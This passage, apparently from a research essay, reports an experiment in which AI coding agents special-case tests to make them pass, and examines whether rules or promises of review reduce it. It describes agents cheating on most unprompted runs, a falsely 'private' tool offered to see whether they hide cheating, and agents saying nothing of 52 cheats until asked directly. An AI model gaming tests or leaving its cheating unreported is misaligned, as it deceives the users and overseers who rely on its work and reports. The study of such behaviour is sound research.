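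| "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." | 1 |

All four sentences reduced cheating by more than chance would explain. On 30 ordinary versions of the tasks, Sonnet solved 28 or 29 whichever sentence it had read, so the sentences did no obvious harm to honest work. When Ghosh ran the tasks again without an added sentence, Sonnet cheated on 24 of them, compared with 22 the first time, which suggests the first result was not a fluke.

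The plain rule worked at least as well as any promise of review, although it mentioned no observer. The promises may therefore have worked by reminding the model that cheating was wrong. Studies of religious priming have a similar problem, since words about juries and police increased giving about as much as words about God. But the rule named the exact form of cheating that these tasks encourage, while the review notices were vaguer or mentioned only cheating and tampering in general. Ghosh's data can't separate the effect of being reminded of the rule from the effect of expecting to get caught.

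He also tested whether the agent would cheat where it thought nobody could see. He told it that he was recording the session, but gave it a second tool that he falsely described as private and unrecorded. If fear of detection were the main restraint, the agent should have moved its cheating to the private tool. It cheated on 4 of the 60 tasks, and never through that tool. It may not have believed the description, or the warning may have changed how it approached the whole task. The study could have detected a return to the original level of cheating but would probably have missed a small shift.

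When Ghosh asked for a final report after the task, including anything the user should know, the agents admitted all 55 of the cheats in the main study. Sonnet and the larger Opus 5.5 had mentioned none of their 52 unprompted. By the time of the report, the agents could no longer change the work. The admissions are encouraging for retirement interviews, but answering a direct question honestly afterwards is different from refraining from cheating.

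Ghosh's experiment has the right timing for continuing evaluation, and the agent in the restraint condition has good reason to expect a judge, but the experiment attaches no stated penalty *L* to a bad review. The agent might still have expected one if its training had taught it that developers correct cheating when they find it. Nor did anyone tell the agent that it would never run again.
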